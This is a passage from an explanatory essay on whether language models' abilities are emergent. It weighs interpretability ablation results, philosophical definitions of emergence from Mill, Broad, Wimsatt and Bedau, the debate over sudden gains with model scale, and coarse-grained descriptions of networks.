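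Such dependence can be measured by removing the two heads separately and then together. Removing A or B alone does not lower the probability of the right name, but removing both lowers it by 48 percentage points. If the heads contributed independently, the separate losses would add up to the joint loss. A large gap between them is a reason not to locate an ability in single components, though the pair may still be a good location. Whether such a gap makes a property emergent is a further question. Language models seem to lie between the extremes, with some operations that researchers can isolate and many that share components or back one another up, so researchers have to determine which description fits each ability.

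### Whether components and geometry compete

In the basic design of a feedforward layer, a neuron takes the inner product of its input weights r with the hidden state h, applies a simple function g, and adds the result to the residual stream along a fixed direction u:

a = g(r·h), then h becomes h + a·u

Removing a neuron with activation a and output weights u subtracts a·u from the hidden state, and multiplying its activation by α adds (α − 1)·a·u. So when Arora and colleagues adjusted their neuron in layer 23, they also moved the hidden state along u, and a researcher who knew only the geometry could have made the same change. The critical single weights also act through the hidden state, by creating one enormous entry in it, so in both cases the component-based and geometric descriptions refer to the same mechanism.

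The descriptions differ when several components write to the same direction. In the two-heads example, removing either head changes nothing, but erasing the entry they share ends the ability. Describing the ability by the entry is simpler and would remain accurate if a third head wrote to it too. But this description leaves out how the model finds the name, which can only be learned by looking at the heads. There is some sign of this difference in real models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compares removing heads with adding a direction computed from patients' transcripts. Both methods produced aphasia-like text, but the effects of the added direction carried over to other tasks more reliably.

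Component descriptions have the advantage that a list of active neurons does not depend on the choice of axes. If an engineer rotated every vector in the residual stream and adjusted the weights that read and write them (along with the normalisation), the vectors' entries would change, but r·h and therefore every neuron's activation would stay the same. Kelly objects, however, that a complete catalogue of circuits would no more be a theory of a language model than a parts list is a theory of an engine. To explain why these neurons together produce "Austin", one has to say which directions they write to and which later components read those directions.

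The sources do disagree about whether an ability is confined to particular components. Singh denies that any ability is, but the sparse circuits and the weights reserved for biology are counterexamples. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons can handle the feedforward layers' part in agreement. For broad abilities such as mathematical reasoning, nobody has found a comparably small set of components that passes the tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity.

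## Which philosophical senses of emergence a neural network meets

Philosophers have used "emergent" for quite different things, so never finding a small set of components for mathematical reasoning wouldn't by itself show that the ability is emergent. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau identifies two features that the definitions share: an emergent phenomenon depends on underlying processes, and it is in some way autonomous from them. A tornado, for example, consists only of air and water, yet it can last while individual molecules come and go. The definitions differ in how much autonomy they require. Even a bicycle would meet the most lenient one, but a neural network would meet the strictest only if it did something other than what its arithmetic determines.

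### Properties that only the whole has

A systemic property is one that a whole has and none of its parts has. Fluidity is an example, because a cup of water is fluid but a single water molecule is not. The philosopher Mario Bunge called all such properties emergent. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler takes the term "systemic" from Achim Stephan and adds two conditions for a weak kind of emergence. The whole must consist only of physical parts, and the parts and their organisation must fully determine the property. This determination is called supervenience, and it means that the property cannot change unless the parts or their organisation change.

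Language models easily meet all three conditions. A whole model can translate French, although each of its feedforward neurons only receives a vector and adds a multiple of another vector to the residual stream. The model's weights, architecture and decoding procedure determine how well it translates. Two exact copies cannot differ in this ability, apart from rounding errors. Two models with different weights can have the same ability, which is consistent with supervenience.

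Clocks and cars meet the conditions too, since no gear in a clock tells the time and no part of a car can drive to Paris. Bedau calls this "nominal" emergence and gives the example of a circle, which consists of points that have no shape. Kistler's example is a person who weighs 70 kilograms. No part of the person's body weighs that much, so the weight is formally a systemic property, although nobody would think of it as emergent.

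A systemic property can also be confined to a small part of the system. The sparse model that closes quotations uses a circuit of 12 nodes to do so. No single node can close a quotation, so the ability is systemic in relation to the nodes, but a researcher can still identify the circuit responsible. Some researchers use "emergence" for abilities that they have traced to a small part of a network. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 20 models in six languages in which fewer than 1 percent of neurons were related to language. Some of these neurons responded to every language, and the study called the formation of this small shared set the emergence of abstract thought.

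A claim of emergence must also specify which whole has the property. Joshi and colleagues attribute many emergent abilities to the model and decoder together, which is correct for systemic properties. The model outputs only probabilities, and the decoder uses them to choose tokens, so writing a French sentence takes both. But a record and a record player also have a systemic property in this sense, since neither can play music alone.

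### Wholes that are more than the sum of their parts

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, proposed a more demanding definition. In *Aggregativity* (1997), he argues that scientists usually call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and that the parts can still explain such a property. For example, an engineer can make an electronic oscillator by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts oscillates alone, but circuit theory predicts the oscillator's frequency from their properties.

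Wimsatt counts a property as emergent if it is not a mere aggregate of the parts' properties. He gives four conditions for being an aggregate, and the mass of a heap of stones meets all four.

| Condition | What it requires | Something that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Intersubstitution | Rearranging parts, or exchanging them for similar ones, makes no difference | A gene, whose activity depends on its place in the DNA |
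| Size scaling | Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property | A stone arch, which collapses if one stone is missing |
| Decomposition and reaggregation | Dividing the system up and regrouping the pieces makes no difference | A resistor, whose pieces do not work like the original |
| Linearity | Parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property | Haemoglobin, whose four units carry oxygen better together than separately |

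An aggregate need not be a sum. If one amplifier doubles a signal and another triples it, the two in series multiply it by six in either order. But the order is irrelevant only if the amplifiers are ideal. If the doubling amplifier cannot output more than 10 volts, an input of 4 volts becomes 24 volts when it is doubled first, but only 10 when it is tripled first. The total amplification then depends on the order, so it is not an aggregate.

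A test of intersubstitution on a network must swap two neurons while leaving some of their connections in place. If an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer and moves all their incoming and outgoing connections with them, every output stays the same, because only the neurons' numbers in the list have changed. Suppose one neuron detects plural subjects and raises the score of "are", while another detects singular subjects and raises the score of "is". If the engineer exchanges only their input weights, the model will score "The keys is" above "The keys are". The ability to make verbs agree therefore depends on how the neurons are connected.

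Size scaling also fails, because removing four critical weights can ruin a model with billions of them, while removing a whole attention head may change almost nothing.

Linearity is more complicated, because part of the calculation is a sum. Just before the final normalisation, the residual stream is the token embedding plus everything the attention heads and neurons have added. If we hold the normalisation's mean and standard deviation fixed, each token's score is the sum of these components' contributions, plus a constant. A researcher can therefore list how much each head and neuron contributed to the score of "are".

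However, these contributions depend on one another. Suppose the score of "are" starts at 0.5. An attention head detects a plural subject, adds 1 to the score directly, and sets an entry in the hidden state to 1. A neuron in a later layer adds 1.5 to the score if that entry is 1 and nothing if it is 0.

| Components working | Score of "are" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neuron | 3.0 | – |
| Head only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
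| Neuron only | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The head contributes only 1 to the sum, but removing it lowers the score by 2.5, because the neuron then has nothing to respond to. The separate losses add up to 4, while removing both components lowers the score by only 2.5. Reaggregation fails for the same reason. If the engineer moved the neuron into the same layer as the head, it would read the entry before the head had written to it, and the score would be 1.5. Even the sum depends on holding the normalisation fixed, since removing a component also changes the mean and standard deviation. Wimsatt warns that apparent aggregates are often the product of "uninspected assumed constancies", and the fixed normalisation is one of these.

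A language model's abilities are therefore emergent in Wimsatt's sense, but so are almost all other properties. The clear exceptions are quantities that physics conserves, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. Even volume is emergent in this sense, because salt water can take up less space than the salt and the water did separately. Wimsatt accepts that emergence is this common, and thinks that finding out which conditions fail, and by how much, is more interesting than calling a property emergent. That approach suits neural networks. In the layer-swapping experiments by Sun and colleagues, for example, the middle layers came closer to being an aggregate than the early ones.

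Kistler objects that interaction between parts is not enough for emergence, because the stones in a heap also attract one another by gravity. But Wimsatt's linearity condition excludes only interactions that affect the property in question, and the stones' attraction does not measurably change the heap's mass. In the head and neuron example, the interaction changes the score directly.

Wimsatt also uses the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between "composed" and "evolved" systems. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, an engineer can fully describe each part in isolation. The parts of an evolved system have developed together, and it may be unclear what the relevant parts are. A neural network resembles both. The formula for a neuron is complete without reference to the rest of the network, but training adjusts all the neurons together, so one can't tell from the formula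 what the neuron contributes to the model's ability to use French.

### Whether the parts entail the abilities

In 1843, John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes combine. Two forces pushing an object produce the sum of what each would have done alone, while two chemicals can react to form a product with properties quite unlike those of either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Mill called laws of the first kind "homopathic" and laws of the second kind "heteropathic", and George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergence" for the philosophical position in 1875. Later writers, following Lewes, called effects that add up "resultants".

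Mill also held that nobody could deduce the laws of life from the laws of its ingredients, and C. D. Broad made this the main criterion for emergence. *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925) describes an ideal of "Pure Mechanism", in which one law governs every pair of particles and one rule of composition extends it to groups. Gravitation comes close, since the pull of many bodies on one particle is the vector sum of their separate pulls. Broad contrasted this with silver chloride. Even a "mathematical archangel" who could see the structure of atoms might be unable to predict the compound's properties without observing a sample. Once chemists had observed some, they could state a law about silver chloride and use it to make predictions, but the law would not follow from anything more general.

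The criterion depends on what the archangel knows. Kistler points out that knowing only how each part behaves in isolation is never enough to predict how the parts will interact, so if the archangel knows only that, every property of a complex system is emergent. If it also knows every law about every combination, nothing is emergent. In the useful version of the test, the archangel knows the parts, their arrangement and general laws that also apply to other systems, but no special law for the system in question.

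Silver chloride was a risky example to choose in 1925, because quantum mechanics was about to explain chemical bonds. Physicists could soon deduce from general laws that two hydrogen nuclei sharing a single electron form a stable molecule. They wrote down the electrical forces between the three particles, calculated the energy at each distance between the nuclei, and found a distance at which it was lowest. Kistler cites Brian McLaughlin's view that such successes largely caused the decline of British emergentism, the school Broad belonged to.

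A trained network's abilities fail the test even more clearly than chemical properties do. The parts are the weights, the architecture specifies their arrangement, and the general laws are the rules of arithmetic, which are the same whether or not a model speaks French. An archangel could use these and the decoding procedure to calculate the model's response to every prompt, or the probability of each response if the decoder draws at random, without any extra law about French. The deduction for silver chloride depended on future science, but a computer already carries out part of the deduction for a language model every time someone uses it.

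David Chalmers's definition of strong emergence requires that truths about a large-scale phenomenon cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the small-scale domain. A model's behavioural abilities do not meet this definition. Other philosophers define strong emergence by causal powers. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, discusses a definition that involves a strong form of "downward causation", in which the whole directly influences its parts in a way that the parts' own properties cannot account for. In a network, this would mean that the ability to speak French made a neuron's activation differ from the value its formula gives, and an engineer who observed such a difference would suspect a hardware fault.

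Bedau accepts a harmless form of downward causation, such as a traffic jam slowing a particular car. The jam consists of other cars, and the chain of blocked cars fully explains the delay. Similarly, the rhyme scheme of a poem that a model has begun may affect which neurons are active when it writes the next line. The earlier lines are part of the input, so the usual formula for computing activations from the input explains this effect too.

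One reply still open to a defender of strong emergence is that the weights entail only which tokens the model outputs, not that the output is a correct translation. This is true, because correctness also depends on facts about French. But the shape of a key does not entail that it opens a certain door either, and nobody calls opening that door an emergent power of the key. Wimsatt's remedy for such cases is to describe a larger system, which here would include French speakers and how they use their words.

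Another reply is that a model might have properties other than behavioural abilities, such as conscious experience. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) treats emergence as dependence combined with some degree of causal and ontological autonomy, and many philosophers think consciousness is the best candidate for a strong form of it. Bedau agrees that consciousness still resists explanation in terms of its parts, though this may only reflect ignorance. If a language model were conscious, its experiences might not follow from its weights. But Singh's argument concerns the knowledge and skills a model expresses in text, which do follow from its weights.

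### Whether one has to run the model to find out

A system's behaviour can follow from its parts and still be very hard to work out. Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, played on an infinite grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One arrangement of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions for hundreds of steps. People had to run the game to learn whether it would grow for ever, and found that it settles into a stable pattern after 1,103 steps.

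In a simpler game that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive as soon as any neighbour is alive, and no cell ever dies. A single living cell therefore grows into a square of (2n + 1)² living cells after n steps. We can calculate that there will be 201², or 40,401, after 100 steps without simulating them.

Bedau calls a large-scale fact about a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means working through the process step by step. The end of the R pentomino's growth meets this definition, while the growth of the square does not. (Stephan uses "weak emergence" in a different sense, as Bedau (2008) notes in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*)

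For a language model, the small-scale rules are the network's arithmetic and the decoding procedure, and the starting conditions are the prompt and any random numbers. Schüle compares language models' abilities to weak emergence because those abilities arise in large, complex systems. The comparison is most plausible for long outputs. When a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a question, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and nobody knows a general way to calculate the last token exactly without generating the others.

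Some long outputs can be predicted without generating every token. If a model always reads exactly the last 1,000 tokens and uses greedy decoding, it will repeat the same choices forever once the same 1,000 tokens recur. When it is stuck in a loop of 20 tokens, simple division gives its millionth token. Such output is not weakly emergent, and neither are the "blinkers" in the Game of Life, which switch between two patterns.

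To show that an output is not weakly emergent, a researcher would need a shortcut that is essentially simpler than running the network, like the formula for the square. A small reduction in computation would not count. For example, one can leave out a neuron with no outgoing connections and still get every output exactly right, but the remaining calculation is still a simulation.

Circuits might let us predict some abilities without running the whole network. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted from the bracket-counting circuit that their sparse model would fail on very long lists. If this kind of reasoning can replace running the network, the ability to close brackets is not weakly emergent, at least in that model.

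Bedau, however, requires a derivation to follow with certainty from the small-scale facts, so generalisations from past runs do not count. In a variant of the Game of Life in which living cells need exactly three living neighbours to survive, every pattern that people have tried soon shrinks to a few stable or blinking remnants. Anyone who knows this can predict that a new pattern will not grow for ever, but Bedau still counts the outcome as weakly emergent, because the prediction rests on experience. By the same standard, a probe that predicts from the first hidden states whether an answer will be correct does not provide a derivation, since researchers have to train it on earlier answers. A high benchmark score does not provide one either. The prediction about brackets is closer to what Bedau requires, but a complete derivation would also have to show that nothing else in the network interferes.

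Whether broad abilities are weakly emergent therefore remains an open question. No one has found a shortcut for mathematical reasoning or proved that none exists, and the history of circuits suggests that researchers will find more shortcuts. Bedau also allows for degrees of weak emergence, including a slightly weaker kind for properties that people could derive without simulation in principle but not in practice. Many abilities of current models are probably emergent in at least this weaker sense.

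### Whether weak emergence is only about our knowledge

One objection is that weak emergence is a fact about people rather than networks, because having to run a model to find out what it will write only shows the limits of our ability to predict it.

Bedau replies that whether a process is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, even if nobody has found them. A being that could calculate millions of times faster than any computer would still have to go through the steps of a weakly emergent process, though it might finish in an instant. If someone later discovered a shortcut, this would change our beliefs about what is weakly emergent, but the shortcut would have existed all along. Similarly, no mathematician, however skilled, can write the square root of 2 as a fraction of whole numbers, because no such fraction exists.

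This answers the charge of ignorance, but a critic can still object that the lack of a shortcut does not make something a real large-scale feature. Bedau partly agrees. In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. A messy arrangement of cells might happen to emit six gliders in a row, and the only explanation for them would be the history of each cell. A "glider gun" also emits gliders, but it would have kept emitting them even if someone had destroyed the first six, and many different arrangements work as guns. Bedau thinks the accidental stream is autonomous only in the sense that we have to simulate it, while the gun belongs to a regularity that exists whether or not anyone describes it.

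*Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds that an emergent large-scale state should be compressible, meaning that a short description captures it, as well as having no shortcut from the small-scale facts. The article uses Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, so that compressibility doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

These replies fit language models well, but they make it harder to call a model's abilities weakly emergent. The exact wording of a 2,000-token answer is a good candidate for weak emergence, because there is probably no shortcut to it. But it is more like the accidental stream of gliders, since a small change in the prompt or the random numbers would produce different wording. An ability is more like the glider gun. A model that can add will give the right sum for many phrasings, and models with quite different weights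 can add too. The ability is therefore a real regularity, but researchers are also most likely to find shortcuts for regularities of this kind, such as the helix that some models use for addition. A model's most robust abilities may therefore not require simulation, even though details such as exact wording probably do.

### Havlík's argument

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the fullest philosophical case that language models' abilities are emergent. Havlík rejects definitions based on sudden gains in large models because they describe how performance changes with model size and leave out what happens inside the network. If researchers had built only large models, the abilities would be the same, even though there would be no smaller models to compare them with.

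Havlík draws on several of the ideas above. Havlík considers a network's ability to recognise cats emergent partly because it belongs to the whole model and not to one neuron or layer. The network must also be nonlinear, because otherwise all its layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Havlík also argues that the abilities cannot be derived analytically from the neurons, or the neurons from the abilities, and calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". Havlík cites Bedau but replaces simulation with "realisation", meaning that the only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire is to train it.

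The point about cats establishes a systemic property, and the point about nonlinearity supports emergence in Wimsatt's sense. Havlík finally argues that the abilities "must be emergent" because neurons produce them jointly but do not have them individually. This inference is valid if "emergent" means systemic, but it would apply equally to the gears of a clock.

The claim of irreducibility is harder to assess because "analytical" can mean two things. If it means that no simple formula leads from the neurons to the abilities, the claim amounts to weak emergence and may well be true of many abilities. But Havlík also writes that nobody could deduce a network's ability to generalise from the activity of each neuron, even in principle. This conflicts with Havlík's statement that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Someone who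 calculated every neuron's activity on every new picture would also have calculated how well the network generalises.

Nobody can work back from a model's abilities to its neurons, because many sets of weights give the same abilities, just as quartz clocks and spring clocks can show the same time. This is not evidence of emergence. Wimsatt argues that we should expect the same of any system with several levels of organisation, including systems that we can explain entirely by their parts.

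Havlík also compares networks to the weather, in which tiny differences can have large effects. The evidence is Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one weight by about one part in ten billion before training can have the same effect as starting again with new random weights. This is good evidence that nobody can predict the final weights without running the training. It is much weaker evidence that abilities are unpredictable. Networks with different weights are often about equally good at their task, like the two image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues compared, so their abilities may be easier to predict than their weights.

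It is still reasonable to apply Bedau's definition to training. Training is a long process in which each step depends on the one before, and its result follows from the data, the starting weights and the training procedure. Whether a shortcut could predict the resulting abilities is a separate question from whether one could predict what the finished model will write. An ability could be weakly emergent in relation to training even if researchers could easily deduce it from the finished weights.

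Lu and colleagues also object that supposedly emergent abilities are not truly emergent, since they result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík has a good reply, which is that inputs are an integral part of how a network works, so a skill that appears only with examples in the prompt is still a skill of the network. This fits the definition of an ability as a disposition under stated conditions. But it only defends the claim that the model has the ability, and the ability could still fail every demanding test of emergence.

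### "Emergent in the classical sense"

Singh calls a model's abilities "emergent in the classical sense", a phrase that usually refers to the views of Mill, Lewes, Broad and C. Lloyd Morgan. According to Jaegwon Kim, most early emergentists, including Broad and Morgan, regarded emergent properties as real features of the world with causal powers of their own, and philosophers now call this view "strong" or "ontological" emergence. If that is what Singh means, the claim is false. Singh's own argument also counts against it, because it derives everything the model writes from the model's vectors, composition function and decoding procedure, and Broad's criterion rules out such a derivation for emergent properties.

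Mill's distinction between causes that add up and causes that do not is a better match. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, Mill was describing how causes interact to produce effects, and one layer of a network acts on the next. Because the layers' contributions do not add up, the result is heteropathic in Mill's terms. But Singh's argument does not use this fact and would work just as well for a network whose layers did not interact.

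Singh's only reason is that the abilities belong to the system and not to specific parts. This is true if it means that no single part has the ability by itself, but then "emergent" says no more than "not in any single part". If it means that no ability is confined to a small group of parts, the claim is substantial, but the sparse circuits are counterexamples. The word "classical" adds no support in either case.

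A clock has systemic properties and depends on how its parts are arranged, and an engineer could deduce everything it does from its gears. The same is true of a language model. Only weak emergence might apply to the model but not to the clock, because a simple formula gives the position of the clock's hands a million seconds from now, while nobody has such a formula for a long piece of generated text. To show that a model's abilities are weakly emergent, Singh would have to argue that there is no shortcut for predicting them. It is not enough that they depend on the organisation of the whole space.

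## Emergence as a sudden gain with scale and as a simpler internal description

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance up to a certain model size and then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. This definition compares a series of models, whereas the philosophical definitions from Mill, Broad and Bedau concern a single system and its parts. Most machine-learning researchers who call an ability emergent do not have the philosophical definitions in mind. Some complexity scientists reject the scale-based definition and want to keep the word for abilities that rest on a simpler description of what happens inside the network.

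### How a metric can produce a jump

The standard example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models from 2020. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey, reports 1 percent accuracy for the model with 6 billion weights, 8 percent for the one with 13 billion and 80 percent for the one with 175 billion. It also lists many similar cases. In one, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design caused the failure. But PaLM, a later model with the same general design and 540 billion weights, scored above chance.

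Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the metric counts it as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵.

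| Chance that each token is right | Average share of tokens right | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% |

The share of correct tokens less than doubles from the first row to the last, while the share of correct answers rises about 25-fold.

A similar calculation removes much of the jump in GPT-3's addition. If we treat each answer as three digits that the model gets right independently, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to 22, 43 and 93 percent per digit. The model sizes are also unevenly spaced. Going from 6 to 13 billion weights is about one doubling, but going from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. The gain per doubling therefore grew from about 6 points to 19 for whole answers, but shrank from about 19 points to 13 for individual digits.

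Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by scoring GPT-3's arithmetic answers with token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. The curves became much smoother. They also used larger test sets, because a small test can miss a weak ability. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-problem test.

The survey objects that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low. The objection is correct, but Schaeffer and colleagues need the measure only to show that the model was improving before its exact-match score rose. The survey's objection to their graphs is stronger. For the larger test sets, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10 to 100 percent looks no bigger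 than one from 1 to 10 percent.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. On six tasks, they found that small models gave the right answers more probability as they grew, even while their scores stayed close to chance. They doubted that this explained everything, since jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where partial credit is not an issue. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because the right option earns nothing until it is more probable than the others. Their better evidence is that a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, showed jumps even under metrics that give partial credit.

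Schaeffer described the result to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI as a lack of evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This mixes two senses of emergence: a sudden gain with scale, and a combined effect that differs from the sum of its parts' separate effects. The earlier example of an attention head and a neuron that depends on it is emergent in the second sense, and would remain so even if models improved smoothly with scale.

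### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Several results since 2023 do not fit the idea that metrics create all the jumps. The survey describes an experiment in which Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with up to 32 billion weights, and scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer. The jumps on two large sets of exam questions remained. Scores on these tests began to rise once the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, whatever the model's size. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. This transition also appeared in a continuous measure of error.

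Sun and Wang examined the scores of more than 5,000 models on 12 public benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. However, their analysis pools models with different training data and designs. If each model family improves suddenly but at a different size, the pooled curve will look gradual.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. A network's weights start as random numbers, and two training runs that differ only in those numbers can produce very different results. Suppose every run scores either 0 or 90 percent on some task, and larger models reach 90 percent more often.

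| Model | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The chance that a training run learns the task rises steadily with model size, but each run either learns it or does not. Because of the cost, most researchers train only one model of each size, so they could see the score jump at any size.

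Zhao and colleagues found this pattern by training at least 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits and testing them on numbers with 40. The runs fell into a successful and an unsuccessful group. To rule out an effect of the metric, they also scored each answer by the model's error on its worst token, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained. Success first became possible with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So there was a minimum size, but it was smaller than a typical scaling curve would have suggested.

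Training hundreds of large language models was too expensive, so one study reset the top of a small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 80 different ways and continued its training on news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the text, one group of models scored close to zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The gap is real, but it arose because the lower group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so it does not show that knowledge or reasoning arrives suddenly.

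*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, argues that metrics explain some of the reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unknown which of the others reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. The prompt and the decoder can also affect the size of a jump. The review describes a study of 22 tasks by Lu and colleagues. When they removed the worked examples from the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks.

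### Why a jump does not show where an ability is

A sudden gain can occur in a network that has almost no organisation. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analyse simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly. The simplest has two weights, a and b. It receives a number x, outputs a·b·x, and has to learn to output x itself, so the product ab has to reach 1. The training step for a is proportional to b, and the step for b is proportional to a. If both start small, they hold each other back at first and then speed each other up. With a = b = 0.01 at the start and inputs of average size 1, the product after a training time t is

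ab = 1 / (1 + 9999·e^(−2t))

| Training time t | Product ab | Same task with a single weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The network with two weights seems to learn nothing for a while and then learns nearly everything, while a network with one weight improves from the beginning. Nam and colleagues used an extended version of this formula to predict how a small ordinary network acquires a series of skills. After being fitted to the first skill, the formula matched the sudden gains on the others, over training time and with more data or weights. We can't tell from such a curve whether the ability depends on two weights or on the arrangement of a whole space.

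Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, located what changed during a sudden gain in ability, but they had to intervene to find it. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size. In one task, the model reads the digits from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and should continue with 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some runs never did. The probability of the right digit stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model.

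The researchers ran the last version before the leap and forced some of its attention heads to use the attention patterns of the version after it. An attention pattern specifies how much a head takes from each earlier position. When the patterns were replaced in up to 16 heads, the earlier version assigned the right answer most of the probability that the later version did. These heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies, which together form the induction head described earlier. The earlier version therefore lacked only the patterns, since the rest of the model could already use them.

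This is a good demonstration, but it has limits. The heads were selected by testing each one separately on the same prompt, which could have missed heads that substitute for each other. The result also concerns only what was missing just before the leap, and the ability may depend on more than that. The evidence about location comes entirely from the patching, because the learning curve would have looked the same if the missing piece had been a feedforward layer or a small adjustment to every weight in the network.

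Abilities that improve gradually with scale are no easier to locate than those that appear suddenly. A model could still rely entirely on a single small circuit to close quotation marks, even if it gets better at this gradually.

### Coarse-grained variables

Wei and colleagues trace their definition to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, from which they take the idea that changes in quantity can lead to changes in quality. Anderson also argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that scientists need new concepts and laws for them because they cannot understand them by simply extrapolating from a few particles. A complete description of a glass of water, for example, would list the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics replaces this list with a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and can still predict how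 the water will flow.

Replacing many detailed variables with a few that still predict the system's behaviour is called coarse-graining, and the laws for the new variables are an effective theory. The coarse variables have to screen off the details, which means that once we know them, the details do not improve our predictions:

P(outcome | coarse variables, details) = P(outcome | coarse variables)

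In 1982, another physicist, John Hopfield, applied this way of thinking to neural networks. A Hopfield network can recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Suppose it has 100 units, each with the value +1 or −1, and let x_i be the value of unit i in the stored pattern. To store the pattern, we set the strength of the connection between units i and j to x_i·x_j. The units then update one at a time. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the strength of the connection between them and adds up the results. It becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

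Suppose 80 units start with the right value and 20 with the wrong one. For a wrong unit, the 80 right units and the 19 other wrong ones give a total of (80 − 19)·x_i = 61·x_i, so it switches to the right value. For a right unit, the total is 59·x_i, so it stays the same. Once every unit has updated, the network has recovered the whole pattern, and it would do so whichever 20 units started out wrong. If fewer than half the units start out right, the network settles into the exact reverse of the pattern. The network has 2^100 possible states, but the number of units that start out right is enough to predict where it will end up. That number gives a very short description of how the network behaves, and recovering the pattern is an ability of the whole network, since no single unit stores the pattern.

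A coarse description can even predict more reliably than a detailed one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a measure of this called effective information, which is how much information, in bits, a system's present state gives about its next state when the system is set to each of its states equally often. Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those same three, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one, the system always stays in whichever of the two remaining states it starts in, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. For a language model, the result would depend heavily on which hidden states we treat as equally likely, since most points in a space with thousands of dimensions are ones that no text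 produces.

### What Krakauer and colleagues propose

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that researchers should call a language model's ability emergent only if coarse-grained variables inside the network predict or explain the behaviour, and the individual weights and activations add nothing further once those variables are known. Success on a test or a surprising result is not enough. A sudden jump is not necessary either, since fluid dynamics gives a coarse-grained description of water without requiring the water to change abruptly.

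They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it requires | A possible case in neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components of the same kind leads to a new organisation with a shorter description | A model acquires an internal representation of syntax as its error falls |
| Criticality | A rapid change, like water freezing, leads to a new organisation | The weights of an image network change their statistical pattern at a critical point |
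| Compression | The system itself uses a compressed representation | A network keeps track of the board while predicting moves in a game |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" from which it builds everything else | A network builds numbers out of a few waves |
| Generalisation | What the system learned on one task works on quite different ones | A model trained on text continues measurements from a physical system |

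(The case of the waves is not theirs. It comes from research on modular addition.)

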